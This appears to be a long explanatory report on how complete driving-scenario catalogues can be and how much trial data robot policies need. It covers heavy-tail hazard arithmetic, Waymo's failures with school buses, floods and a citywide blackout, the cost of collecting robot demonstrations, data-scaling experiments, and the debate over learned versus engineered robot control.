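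In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) show how much the sorting matters. They cut drone recordings of German motorways into three-second clips, each showing one car and up to eight neighbours. A neural network compressed each clip into a short list of numbers and assigned it to the nearest entry in a catalogue of typical clips. They made three catalogues of different sizes and ran Hauer and colleagues' calculation on each, assuming an undiscovered category that occurs once in 1,000 clips.

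| Categories in the catalogue | Clips needed to see every category with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

By this test, the training set of 9,841 clips is complete with 64 categories but far from complete with 128. The increase in the number of clips required probably comes from the known categories rather than the undiscovered one. If a category occurred once in 9,841 clips, a new collection would need about 3 × 9,841 ≈ 29,500 clips to include it with 95% probability, which is close to the number required for 128 categories. A coarser catalogue avoids the problem by merging rare clips with common ones, but it may group situations that need different responses. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the right number of categories.

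Their exact figures deserve little weight, because they ran far fewer simulations than their own accuracy target required. They also balanced the clips so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, which isn't true of real traffic. The network assigns every clip to the nearest category, however far away that category is, so it would put a car reversing along the motorway into an existing category. Engineers can use the calculation as a guide to how much to record, but they need an additional rule, such as a maximum distance, to recognise a new situation.

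Fixed lists of categories have a similar limitation. Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *SCOUT*, train a program to label driving scenes with 95 types of conflict, such as rear-end and head-on, taken from a large study of human drivers. The labels can show that a fleet has rarely met one of these types, but not that the list lacks a type. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether scenarios from driving data cover all relevant aspects of a car's design domain. Roßberg and colleagues make the same criticism of this method, which describes scenarios with tags and so can't detect a situation nobody has made a tag for.

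### When repairs hardly help

Suppose a driverless car faces 100,000 different hazards and meets each one once in a billion miles on average. Any one of them is negligible, but together they produce a surprise about every 10,000 miles. The developers test the car on the road and fix each fault as it appears. After 10 million miles they have dealt with about 1,000 hazards. The other 99,000 remain, and the average distance between surprises has risen from 10,000 miles to about 10,100.

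Now suppose a second car faces only ten hazards, each of which it meets once in 100,000 miles. Like the first car, it gets a surprise every 10,000 miles, so at the start nobody could tell the two apart by their failure rates. But after a million miles the developers of the second car have almost certainly met all ten hazards.

With N hazards that each occur p times per mile, the expected rate of surprises after T miles of driving and repairing is

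N · p · e^(−pT)

| Miles driven, with every fault repaired | Miles per surprise, 100,000 rare hazards | Miles per surprise, 10 commoner hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10,001 | 27,000 |
| 1 million | 10,010 | 220 million |
| 100 million | 11,000 | practically none left |
| 1 billion | 27,000 | practically none left |

This is the heavy-tail argument, named after the long stretch of rare events at the end of a probability distribution. Koopman gives another example, in which a car has a surprise every million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 hazards, they meet each one about ten times and with luck can fix them all. If there are 100,000, they meet 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises to only 1.01 million miles.

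In 2018, Koopman was tentative about whether real roads have a heavy tail. His slide on the subject has a question mark in its title, and the abstract of his position paper, in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), says only that such a distribution "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. He is more definite in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, where he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and found too many rare cases to catch them all. He supports this with examples and the industry's experience rather than a measured distribution.

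Developers can get some evidence of whether the tail is heavy by logging every encounter with a known hazard, including hazards the car has handled correctly since a repair. In the first example above, the log would contain about 990 hazards that occurred once and about five that occurred twice after 10 million miles. In the second, most hazards would appear around ten times after a million miles. A log in which almost every hazard appears only once suggests a heavy tail, for the same reason that types seen once raise the Good–Turing estimate.

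The strongest objection is to the assumption that each repair removes exactly one hazard. Suppose the 100,000 hazards fall into 1,000 families of 100, and repairing one member repairs the whole family. The car then meets each family once in 10 million miles on average, and 10 million miles of testing removes about 63% of the hazards instead of 1%. A rule to stop for any large object in the lane could repair a whole family, because it covers sofas, ladders and kangaroos without naming them. A learned policy might also generalise from one strange object to others. The number of hazards therefore matters less than the number of separate repairs they need, which depends on the robot as well as the world.

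Repairs can also achieve less than they do in the model. Koopman warns that new training data may not correct the behaviour it was meant to correct, and that changes in the world add hazards while developers are removing others. Many of his examples combine ordinary things. A person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign is probably waiting to cross, and the car can go once the person has crossed. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around. A list with separate entries for "person" and "stop sign" covers neither situation properly. Even a pairwise suite could include a person beside a stop sign in every test and never vary whether the person is holding it up.

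### How developers decide that they have enough

If a calculation could show when a list is complete, companies would probably use it. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving, at nine companies in six countries. None reported an established method for telling when scenario coverage is sufficient. Two described a saturation criterion, which means testing until the car's behaviour stays consistent over enough recorded miles, and one of these said it was hard to decide what counted as enough. Others mentioned engineering experience, or simply the time and money available.

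Saturation is a reasonable criterion for common situations but a poor one for a heavy tail of rare ones. The car in the first example above has almost the same failure rate after a million miles as at the start, and that steady rate could make the system look mature and stable. Nine interviews can't establish what the industry does in general, especially since the researchers recruited seven of the participants through their own contacts. But if a standard method existed, at least one of nine practitioners at different companies would probably have mentioned it.

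Research offers testers more help with producing scenarios than with deciding when to stop. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at one carmaker proposed 12 questions about testing automated driving, half of them about completeness. The researchers then searched the literature on the two questions the practitioners rated highest. Both questions were about end-to-end systems, which use learning for the whole path from sensors to driving. The researchers selected 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen present ways to generate critical scenarios, and one addresses completeness.

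The ratio of 16 to one exaggerates the gap. Only one of the two questions was about completeness, and the search excluded work that doesn't explicitly target end-to-end systems, so Hauer and colleagues' method would not have qualified. The method in the one paper that did qualify selects real scenarios for each driving skill, such as changing lanes, and learns how their parameters vary together to generate plausible variations. It doesn't guarantee completeness either. The practitioners liked it but still wanted to know what coverage to aim for and how coverage relates to safety.

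### What went wrong with Waymo's cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had failures that show different ways a scenario list can fall short. (A later section covers its overall crash record.) Companies and their supporters often describe such failures as edge cases. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and argues that this includes any mistake by a car without an equipment defect. By that definition, every such mistake looks like a shortage of training data. To decide what to repair, it is more useful to ask whether the engineers had foreseen the situation, and whether the intended response was wrong or the car failed to carry it out.

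American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars repeatedly passed such buses. In 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began to investigate a case in Atlanta in which a Waymo car stopped and then drove around the front of the bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more violations after a software update, and NHTSA asked Waymo about the fix. Waymo recalled the software that December.

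A longer list of broad situations would almost certainly not have prevented this, because the rule is in every driver's handbook. The Atlanta car stopped at first, which suggests but doesn't prove that the software detected a reason to stop and then failed to keep the car there. More detailed entries might have helped. An engineer could vary whether the stop arm is out or folded back, which side the car approaches from, and how long the bus stays, and require the car to wait until the arm folds.

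There is some evidence against the other obvious remedy, more training data. Koopman cites a *Wired* report of March 2026 about a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for its buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour hard to correct, but calls this speculation. The heavy-tail arithmetic above assumes that recording the right situation is enough to repair the fault. The district's attempt shows that it isn't always enough, though it doesn't show that no data would have worked.

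**Flooded roads.** The car could slow down for the water and still drive into it, so the list probably covered flooded roads in some form. It more likely failed to separate shallow water, where slowing down is correct, from deep water, where the car has to stop or turn back. Separating them requires choosing a cut-off depth, and the depth of muddy water is hard to judge from its surface.

Recordings of floods would help only if they included the depth or the outcome. Human drivers also slow for puddles and carry on, so a policy that copies them could learn to do the same in deep water. A written rule to stop whenever the depth is uncertain might have prevented the failure without new data, but it would cause many unnecessary stops. Both points are inferences from the vehicle's behaviour, which could also have come from a fault in perception.

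Waymo's cars have also had trouble with construction zones, including those on freeways, and with police officers directing traffic. Both situations are foreseeable, but they are difficult because they vary so much. Cones and temporary markings override the map differently at each site, and an officer's wave can mean "come forward" or "go around", depending on where the officer is facing and what the other cars are doing.

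More data seems more likely to help with construction zones than with the other failures. Koopman says a system may never learn about people in high-visibility vests, in part because its training may avoid construction zones, and his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. If a fleet's usual routes avoid roadworks, deliberately driving through them would help, but another million miles on the usual routes wouldn't. Recordings of hand signals would need to include the surrounding traffic and the officer's intention, because a list of gestures alone would miss that context. This is again inference, and the cause could differ between incidents.

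In December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across much of San Francisco. *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, a commentary on driverless cars, reports that hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic. It attributes the stalls to a lack of training for a citywide outage, despite the company's claim of 100 million driverless miles.

Waymo's explanation points to a different cause. Its cars already treated a crossing with a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm its decision before going. So many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

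Here is an example of how this can happen, using invented numbers. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, 600 cars that each ask once an hour send ten requests a minute, and hardly any car has to wait. In a blackout, suppose each moving car reaches a dark signal every three minutes and asks for help at one in four, or once every 12 minutes on average. With all 600 cars moving, the fleet would send 50 requests a minute. Waiting cars would accumulate until only 480 were moving, since 480 cars send the 40 requests a minute that the workers can answer. The other 120 would be standing still at any given time, for about three minutes each. If the cars asked at every second signal instead, 360 would be standing still, for about nine minutes each.

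No test of a single car at a dark crossing could reveal this, since a single car would get its answer at once. The engineers needed a scenario that tested the whole fleet and its remote workers together. A longer list would have prevented the failure only if it had included that scenario, and more recordings of dark signals would have helped only by making the cars confident enough to ask less often. The blackout also breaks the independence assumption in both estimates above. Although the 7,000 crossings look like ample experience of dark signals, they count as only one trial of a citywide power failure.

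Koopman thinks robotaxis will need remote workers for a long time because the tail of rare situations is too heavy to remove by training. For this to be safe, the car has to recognise when it needs help, and the worker has to understand the scene, have the time and controls to act, and rarely make mistakes. A car that drives into deep water without requesting help fails the first requirement. In the blackout, the cars requested help but the workers couldn't respond in time. Koopman wants companies to plan staffing for surges like this, and for hurricanes and earthquakes they haven't yet experienced. They can test such a plan without driving by sending simulated requests to the real team of workers and measuring how long each answer takes.

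## Collecting trials to build a learned behaviour

Engineers who train a policy usually work in a loop:

1. Choose the range of tasks, objects and places that the policy should handle.
2. Record demonstrations, or let the robot make attempts by itself.
3. Label each trial as a success or a failure.
4. Train the policy.
5. Run it on the robot and see where it fails.
6. Record more trials of the kind that failed, and train again.

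People collecting trials can easily drift towards simple tasks and nearby objects. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes how 50 people at 13 institutions avoided this. In each new place, the collector listed the tasks possible there, and a program picked one at random before each trial. From time to time, the program also prompted the collector to nudge the robot's base, change the lighting, or add and remove objects.

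When a robot makes attempts by itself, it also needs a way to label them. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) had a robot grasp at objects on a cluttered table, lift them 20 cm and check the force sensor in its gripper. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) counted a grasp as successful if the fingers stopped more than 1 cm apart. This test missed thin objects, so they added a second one. The robot dropped whatever it held and compared pictures of the bin from before and after.

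In Pinto and Gupta's experiment, the last step of the loop made trials more useful. Their robot first grasped at random, and 8% of 40,287 attempts succeeded. They trained a network on the results to predict which grasps would work, then used it to choose the next 7,307 attempts, of which 38% succeeded. This second stage produced 2,807 successful grasps, almost as many as the 3,245 from the random stage. Its failures were also more informative, because the network had predicted that many of those grasps would work.

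### How small errors carry the robot off course

Demonstrations mostly show a task going well. If the mug policy steers the gripper 5 mm to the left of anywhere a demonstrator went, the camera image differs slightly from every recorded image. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, and may take the gripper further away. Very skilled demonstrators can make this worse, because they rarely stray and so rarely record a way back. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because a mistake on one photograph doesn't change the next.

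Yue (2025), in *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale*, gives a simple calculation for a program that generates artificial recordings one step at a time. If each step has a 1% chance of leaving the intended path and the program never finds its way back, the chance that it has strayed by step 200 is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The same arithmetic applies to a policy that can't recover from a slip. A mug trial of 500 time steps, with a 0.1% chance of slipping at each step, fails about 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). If the policy learns to recover from nine slips in ten, it fails about 5% of the time (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰). Making slips ten times rarer would help just as much, so engineers can teach the policy either to avoid slips or to recover from them, whichever is easier. These figures assume a slip is equally likely at every step, which is a simplification because most of the danger in hanging a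 mug comes in the last few centimetres.

To teach recovery, engineers need recordings of the situations that the policy reaches when it acts. A method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) collects them directly. The policy acts, an expert supplies the correct action for each situation the policy reaches, and the engineers add these corrections to the data and train again. On a real robot, an operator can watch the arm and take over when it drifts.

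Cadene and colleagues cite a 2024 method, HIL-SERL, that combines such interventions with reinforcement learning. They report near-perfect success on difficult manipulation tasks after one to two hours of training on a real robot. This is very little robot time, but a person has to be ready to intervene, and engineers still need to test the policy on other objects and in other rooms. Corrections can also help when more ordinary demonstrations no longer do. In simulated cup stacking, *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports that success levelled off as the number of demonstrations grew, then rose again when training drew on the policy's failures.

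### What 100,000 trials cost

At two minutes per trial, 100,000 trials take about 3,300 robot-hours. Ten robots working eight hours a day need about 42 days to complete them. If each robot needs its own operator, the operators' combined labour equals almost two years of full-time work for one person.

This assumes that every robot runs all day, every day. In past projects, the real pace can be much slower. The most useful comparison is with two large collections of demonstrations, DROID and the one described in *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which was recorded in office kitchens and copies of those kitchens.

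| Collection | Trials | Robots | Time | Trials per robot per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | 50,567 grasps | 1 | 700 hours | about 650, in a nine-hour day |
| Levine and colleagues | about 800,000 grasps | 6 to 14 | 2 months | 950 to 2,200 |
| Brohan and colleagues | about 130,000 demonstrations | 13 | 17 months | about 19 |
| Khazatsky and colleagues | about 92,000 demonstrations, 76,000 of them successful | 18 | 12 months | about 14 |

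Ten robots working at the pace of Brohan and colleagues would need 17 months for 100,000 trials instead of 42 days. At DROID's pace, they would need almost two years. Levine and colleagues collected that many in about a week. Except in the first row, the figures in the last column are averaged over calendar days, including weekends and time when machines were idle, so the robots could probably have gone faster than these figures.

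Much of the difference comes from the task. Grasping from a bin almost resets itself, because the robot can drop the object back in and try again. Levine and colleagues sloped the sides of the bins so that nothing could get stuck in a corner, and people only had to switch on the system and change the objects. Pinto and Gupta kept the table cluttered so that if one object rolled away, there was always another to grasp. But a robot learning to put a mug on a rack can't try again with that mug until a person or another program takes it off.

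DROID's collectors also had to move the robots, which stood on wheeled desks, and position and calibrate the cameras in every new place. Karl Pertsch, one of the project's lead researchers, told Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that a colleague spent a lot of time driving robots around in rented vans. The successful trials average only 17 seconds each and total 350 hours. Over the year, the 18 robots together produced about one hour of useful recording a day.

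Even 100,000 trials may not be enough for a simple skill. Levine and colleagues trained their grasping network on different portions of their data and tested it by having the robot empty a bin of unfamiliar objects. With roughly the first eighth of the data, about 100,000 attempts, the robot failed in 47.5% of 120 grasps, no clear advantage over a hand-designed program that failed in 51%. The failure rate fell to 37% with a quarter of the data, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it. However, the later attempts were also better, because an improved network chose them and moved the gripper in more steps, so the decline reflects both more data and better data.

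### Why a prototype is the hard case

A company with a new robot often has only a few prototypes. With three, the 100,000 trials take 139 working days, or more than six months, even if nothing breaks. *Physical AI* notes that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. A damaged gripper on one of the three prototypes may stop a third of the data collection.

The robot's design may also change before the collection is complete. Brohan and colleagues tested an extreme case by training a policy only on 209,000 successful grasps from one type of robot arm, then running it on a different robot. It succeeded in 0% of trials. This was a much harsher test than a new gripper on the same arm, because the two robots looked and moved differently and the old data came from reinforcement learning in another setting. But when the researchers added the old recordings to the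 second robot's own demonstrations, its success at picking objects from a bin rose from 22% to 39%, and its success at its usual tasks barely changed. After a hardware revision, engineers should expect to record some new trials, but they can keep the old ones and test whether they help.

Wear changes the hardware more gradually. The grippers in Levine and colleagues' experiment wore unevenly over the months, and the cameras sat at slightly different angles. This variety helped, because the policy learned to correct the gripper's movements using the camera images instead of relying on exact geometry. A version that chose a grasp once and then moved without visual feedback failed about twice as often (34% against 17.5%). A single prototype can't supply this variety, so a policy trained on one may come to depend on its quirks, and testing on the same machine won't reveal this.

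Engineers can reduce the number of trials on the prototype by recording demonstrations with a hand-held copy of the gripper, without using a robot. However, Khazatsky and colleagues note that this limits the camera view and that a person's arm moves differently from the robot's. Engineers can also add simulated trials. When Brohan and colleagues did this for objects that appeared in no real recording, the real robot's success rate with those objects rose from 23% to 87%.

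### How large the collections have become

Collections of robot trials have come to cover more places since 2016, but the number of trials hasn't grown steadily. Khazatsky and colleagues list an earlier collection, MT-Opt, with 800,000 trials of two kinds of action, all in a single scene. DROID has a tenth as many trials but covers 564 scenes in 52 buildings. They counted a scene as new only if the robot's workspace changed substantially, so moving the objects on a table didn't count. Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from many laboratories, had 1.4 million trials from 311 scenes when they made the comparison. Pertsch puts its total length at about 2,000 hours.

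Hobbyists and small laboratories have added many small datasets. Cadene and colleagues count more than 16,000 shared datasets from over 2,200 contributors by September 2025. More than half come from a family of robot arms that cost about €225 each. Datasets from these arms average about 15 trials, compared with about 1,600 for the Panda, a common research arm. Cadene and colleagues also say that people can train a good policy for one task from as few as 50 trials, but have to retrain it whenever the conditions change.

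The largest figures are company claims. Generalist AI says it trained its GEN-0 model on more than 270,000 hours of real manipulation data, according to a 2025 company blog post cited in *Physical AI*. That is about 770 times as much as DROID, and one robot running day and night would need 31 years to record it. Scale AI, which sells training data, told Davison that it had collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in one year, using human operators and autonomous robots. Neither total measures how many different tasks and places the hours cover, or how much of the material repeats.

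Generalist also claims that the model's error falls predictably as data grows, at least for models with seven billion or more parameters, while models with about one billion stop improving. But this error measures how well the model predicts recorded data that it wasn't trained on. The next study found that models with lower prediction error often don't perform better on a real robot.

Pertsch expects robot data to become much cheaper once robots record it while doing paid work. Yue describes the same hope as a flywheel, in which more robots produce more data, which leads to better policies and then more customers. The first robots have to be good enough for someone to pay for, and it is hard to predict how fast they would then improve. *Teach and Grow* (2026) argues that existing measurements mostly cover the period before deployment and don't directly describe a robot that keeps learning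 at work.

### New places or more demonstrations

An engineer who can collect 1,600 demonstrations must decide whether to record them all in one kitchen or in many. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), by Lin and colleagues, is the most thorough test of this choice on real hardware. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and ran more than 15,000 trials on robots.

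Their two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. For each task, they made three sets of recordings:

- 32 different objects in one place
- one object in 32 different places
- 32 places, each with its own object

The researchers recorded 120 demonstrations for each object or place. They trained policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects or places, using between a thirty-second of the demonstrations and all of them. They tested each policy only on objects or places missing from its training data. A tester awarded up to three points for each stage of the task, and these were converted to a score between 0 and 1. To keep the tester from favouring one policy, the researchers picked the policy for each trial at random from several and tested every policy from the same starting positions.

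Adding new objects and places consistently improved the scores, but adding more demonstrations soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, each with its own object, the scores levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per place. In the largest set, with four objects in each of 16 places, they levelled off at 800 demonstrations out of more than 6,400, so most of the recordings added almost nothing. Recording several objects in each place helped when there were few places but made little difference with 16.

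They therefore recommend going to as many places as possible, using a different object in each, and recording about 50 demonstrations there. They tested this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people recorded the data for both in one afternoon. In eight places that weren't in the training data, the robot succeeded in 87.5% of the towel trials and 90% of the charger trials, though the rates varied considerably between places. These policies learned from demonstrations alone, without corrections, so compounding errors don't necessarily ruin a short task.

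For the mug arm, the recipe would mean 50 demonstrations in each of 32 kitchens, with a different mug and rack in each. But an arm that hangs 100 mugs a day with 90% success still fails ten times a day, and the last few per cent look expensive. Lin and colleagues fitted their results with a power law,

1 − score = β · X^α

where X is the number of places with their own objects, and α is a negative number that sets how quickly the shortfall shrinks. For the mouse task, the fit predicts a score of 0.99 with 1,191 places. At 50 demonstrations each, this comes to about 60,000. The robot scored about 0.93 with 32 places, so cutting the remaining shortfall to a seventh would take 37 times as many places.

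This prediction extends a line through six points far beyond the largest of them, and Lin and colleagues did not test it. They also warn that more delicate tasks may need more than 50 demonstrations per place. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) similarly argues that variety helps a policy handle more situations but doesn't make its movements more precise.

### What later tests found

Other experiments on real robots mostly agree that variety helps. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) reports that DROID's researchers compared two equally large subsets of their data, and policies trained on the one with fewer scenes did worse in unfamiliar conditions. The paper also describes a 2025 experiment that varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data fixed. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with more locations, and with 104 it came close to that of a policy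 trained in the test homes.

In 2022, Brohan and colleagues compared the effects of task variety and data quantity. With all the data, the average success rate in unfamiliar conditions was 73%. It fell to 54% when they removed a quarter of the instructions, and with them only 3% of the data, and to 50% when they kept every instruction but discarded about half of the data. The tests were small, so the exact figures don't mean much. On unfamiliar instructions, for example, a policy trained on 37% of the data did slightly better than one trained on 51%.

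How much variety helps remains uncertain. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) tested 76 policies on 16 unfamiliar objects, with 30 trials per object, and found diminishing gains that a simple power law didn't fully capture. For one of its two tasks, the estimated exponent α was −0.76, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.99 to −0.53. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth would take about 10 times as many objects at the favourable end of that interval and 77 times as many at the other, so a team that plans its data collection from such a curve could easily be wrong by a factor of seven.

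More data can still help when variety grows with it or is already high. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports an average score of 0.28 for a policy without earlier training on a large general collection. The score rose to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations of such training and to 0.58 with a million. The paper concludes that more data offers a clear path to better robots, but the improvement looks slow. Ten times as much data reduced the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 by about a fifth, from 0.53 to 0.42. If that rate continued, halving the remaining shortfall would take nearly a thousand times as much data.

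The clearest disagreement comes from simulation. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a picking policy trained on 50,000 simulated trials. More trials helped, but more environments had little effect. More kinds of object helped in simulation but not on the real robot. The researchers suspect that differences in shape and contact matter more than differences in what the room looks like. That would fit *Real2Worlds2Real*, where 1,000 simulated demonstrations were more useful when spread over more worlds, since those worlds differed in their objects and layout as well as their backgrounds. Real kitchens also differ in many ways at once, including counter height and clutter.

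Variety has diminishing returns in simulation too. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), a simulated artificial hand succeeded with 27% of unfamiliar objects after training on 10 objects and 42% after training on 100, with little improvement beyond about 75. *Physical AI* calls for experiments that vary quantity and variety separately while keeping the training method fixed. Collecting real demonstrations in more places is good advice, but until there are more of these experiments, nobody can say with much confidence how many places a new task will need.

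### Situations that nobody listed

The main argument for learning is that a policy can handle variations that no engineer listed. In Levine and colleagues' experiment, the robot pushed one finger into the middle of soft objects such as sponges, and gripped hard objects from both sides. The policy learned this difference from enough attempts with both kinds of object, without a programmed rule about softness. To script the same behaviour, an engineer would have to realise that softness matters, find a way to detect it, and write a second grasp.

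Brohan and colleagues' robot carried out 76% of 21 instructions that were missing from its training data. However, these instructions combined familiar actions with familiar objects, and the researchers say that the policy can't produce a completely new motion. The robot succeeded in 97% of trials with familiar instructions and 83% with distracting objects nearby, but only 59% with new kitchens and counter surfaces. Levine and colleagues, who recorded every grasp on a flat surface, thought their method was unlikely to work well on shelves.

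More training can make a policy worse at what it wasn't trained on. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) describes simulated training with a single object in up to 16 scenes. Success in new scenes rose by more than 30 percentage points with both training methods. With new objects, both methods at first did worse than the starting policy, and only one recovered as the researchers added scenes. Training on several objects did transfer to new objects with one of the methods, but only once there were eight training objects.

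An average over all new situations would hide this, so the mug arm needs separate results for new mugs in a familiar kitchen, familiar mugs in new kitchens, and new mugs in new kitchens. (The next section covers whether more data will eventually be enough, or whether a robot will always need some written rules.)

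## Choosing between rules and learning, or combining them

In May 2025, a large robotics conference in Atlanta ended with a debate on whether data will "solve" robotics. One side argued that robots will learn most of what they need from recordings, and the other that they will still need models, meaning mathematical descriptions of motion, force and contact written by people. That August, *Science Robotics* published a summary titled "Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?" and an editorial by the moderator, Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley.

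### What each side argued

MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* reports that Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for learning from data. Rus said that physical models work in controlled surroundings but that their assumptions fail elsewhere, and that no such model captures a task like folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team recorded more demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program. This is encouraging, but such a demonstration doesn't show how often the robot fails.

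Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Lausanne and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for models. Kaelbling warned of systems "that work, until they suddenly don't". Billard said that robot data is scarce and that collecting more of the same is wasteful, because only new information helps. Park objected to the cost of data and computing, and pointed out that a robot that handles more than 99 per cent of cases can still cause a catastrophe in the rest.

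According to MIT CSAIL, the sixth speaker, Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech, favoured a hybrid approach. Grassmann (2025), who discusses the recorded debate in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, puts Garg on the data side, where he argued that complex tasks need a lot of empirical work before anyone can find elegant models for them. Both accounts may be right, because the organisers assigned the sides and let the speakers move towards their own opinions later, and Grassmann places all six near the middle.

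The disagreement matters most for rare situations. Rus said that recordings capture rare but critical events that programmers would miss. But recordings contain such events only about as often as they happen, so 100,000 independent trials will include about ten examples of an event that occurs once in 10,000 trials. Programmers can write a rule for an event that has never occurred, but only if somebody thinks of it.

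### The 100,000-year data gap

In the editorial *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates how far robot data lags behind language data. A person would need about 100,000 years to take in the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he counted held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in under a year. At that rate, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT will be ready in 100,000 years.

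The reading time of 100,000 years is plausible for recent language models. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, says the biggest ones learn from tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, someone who never slept would read about 175 million tokens a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years. But the earlier GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, which would take only 1,700 years to read, so the size of the gap depends heavily on which language model the robot is supposed to match.

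The weakest assumption is that the collection rate stays constant. If the total doubled every year, it would grow from one year of data to 100,000 years' worth in about 17 years. It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a reply to the debate, gives reasons to expect the rate to rise. A mobile kit with four arms now costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to, and people can record demonstrations with hand-held tools, without a robot.

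Private collections have grown quickly. Generalist AI, whose 270,000 hours the previous section mentioned, reports half a million hours of data in *GEN-1*, the announcement of its 2026 model. That is 57 years, which would reduce Goldberg's gap from a factor of 100,000 to about 1,750. However, the figure is the company's own, and public data has grown far less. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks in September 2026 had 3,500 hours, or less than five months, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

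Money partly determines how fast the total can grow. Goldberg told The Robot Report, in *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), that eight hours of steering a robot produce only eight hours of data. 100,000 years of data would therefore take 876 million hours of steering. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the operators would cost about $17.5 billion, which is very expensive but not impossible. Buying the robots and replacing bad recordings would add to that cost.

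Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg expects them to need more, because physical tasks are more complex. But an hour of reading and an hour of robot recordings don't necessarily contain equal amounts of useful information, and many recordings are redundant. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, results levelled off after about 50 demonstrations per place. The calculation also concerns a robot that can do almost anything, so it is little help in estimating how much data an arm that only hangs up mugs would need.

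The gap would shrink further if robots could learn from data recorded without them. There are three main candidates:

- **Recordings of people.** O'Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that NVIDIA has collected a million hours of people doing tasks, with their heads and hands tracked, and published a tenth of them. Such recordings lack joint forces and touch, and a human hand can move in ways a gripper can't.
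- **Internet video.** Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, but researchers can't yet extract precise finger movements from flat images.
- **Simulation.** It works well for walking and much less well for handling objects. Understanding AI describes a project at the Allen Institute for AI that generated 5,704 hours of simulated trials. The resulting policy could put an apple on a plate with a real robot, but the researchers left tasks such as fitting a peg into a hole for later. Hanging a mug handle on a peg is a similar problem.

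Generalist again makes the strongest claim for transfer. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), the company says GEN-1 reaches 99% success on certain tasks after about one hour of data from the robot being used. If that held for most tasks, a new robot would need very little data of its own, but the company also says the model doesn't solve all tasks.

The 100,000-year figure is therefore not much use as a forecast. It does show that robotics has no existing store of data like the text on the internet, and that somebody has to pay for most of the data the field uses.

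### Engineered modules first, learning later

The data flywheel from the previous section can't start until robots are good enough for someone to pay for them. Goldberg proposes reaching that point with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. Engineers divide the task into modules, use geometry and physics where these work, and use learning for the rest. The working robots then record data that improves them and helps them learn related skills.

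Goldberg's main example is Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages. Over four years they have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of robot data, or about 520 packages an hour per machine. Goldberg says a machine drops a package a few times an hour and a person picks it up. At three drops an hour, the failure rate would be about 0.6%. He co-founded Ambi and has a commercial interest in this approach. He also cites Waymo, but says only that he has been told it combines engineering with learning in this way.

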